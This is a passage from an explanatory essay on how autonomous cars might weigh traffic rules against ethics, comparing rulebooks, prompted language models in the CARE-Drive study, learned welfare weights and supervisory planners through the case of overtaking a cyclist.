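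Predictability is therefore a stronger reason to avoid some breaches than others. On a road with double yellow lines, an oncoming driver has good reason to expect a clear lane. The car could respect that expectation by crossing only where it can see that the lane will stay empty until it returns.

Software can at least make breaches of traffic rules easier to audit. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes systems that store each rule with its exceptions. If a car breaks a rule to avoid a crash, the log records both the breach and the exception that permitted it. This record helps a court afterwards, but it doesn't help a driver surprised by the manoeuvre.

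Reed and colleagues doubt that either written rules or training examples could settle all these cases. They argue that training a car on examples would not give it the reasons an action was right or a way to justify the action in court. They propose that elected legislators consult the public, then define an explicit goal for the car and revise it with experience. Machine learning would still handle tasks such as recognising objects and keeping in lane.

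### Three ways of combining the approaches

One method uses principles to limit what the car learns. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's hybrid is one example. It tests proposed actions against explicit principles and uses observation to supply the facts. Ranked "rulebooks", in which a higher rule overrides a lower one, are another. The car learns the customs of the road but not the habits its rules forbid. However, the rules are rigid, and the car still learns drivers' faults that the rules allow. If the rules set no minimum passing distance, a car trained on drivers who pass too close will do the same.

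Instructions in plain language set looser limits. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, showed the cyclist scene to GPT-4.1, a language model that can also interpret images. When the prompt gave no reasons, the model chose to stay behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. When the prompt included the experts' 13 kinds of reason, with avoiding physical harm always first, it chose to overtake in 20 of 30 runs. It did so in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason in steps. The team selected the model and prompt partly for their agreement with the experts, so that agreement is not independent evidence that the method works.

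The researchers then added an oncoming vehicle and varied the details. According to their statistical model, increasing the time to a collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds raised the probability of overtaking from 12 to 74 per cent, which is sensible. But mentioning that the passenger was in a hurry lowered the probability to about 6 per cent, and a longer wait behind the cyclist had no significant effect. Limiting the explanation to a few sentences cut the probability to 0.2 per cent, although the length of an explanation has no bearing on whether it is right to overtake. GPT-4.1 is an old model and newer ones may be steadier, but the result shows that written reasons can influence a model without reliably controlling it.

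Another method keeps the formula of a welfare function but learns its weights from people's judgements, much as the ethical goal function of Gros and colleagues does with a wider set of features. It is easy to audit and adapts to new risks without new rules. But it still needs accurate predictions, and it has every weakness of the survey that supplies the weights. Whether the car overtakes to save five minutes may depend on whether people equate a serious injury with one million lost minutes or ten million. Few people have ever made that comparison, so a change of wording could easily move their answers from one figure to the other.

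The supervision framework is a third method, which uses human reasons to check a planner. Engineers can add it to an existing planner without rebuilding the planner, and the scores give an investigator a record of whose reasons triggered a change. But the supervisor can't improve on the paths the planner can find. It also inherits any mistakes in the scores, such as rating a passenger stuck 13 metres behind a bicycle as fully satisfied.

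A car could use all three methods at once, but someone would have to decide which takes precedence. Behind the cyclist, a legal limit might forbid crossing the lines while the learned weights favoured it. If the limit took precedence, the supervisor would keep triggering new plans as the driver's score fell, but the planner would find no permitted way past and the car would stay behind the bicycle.
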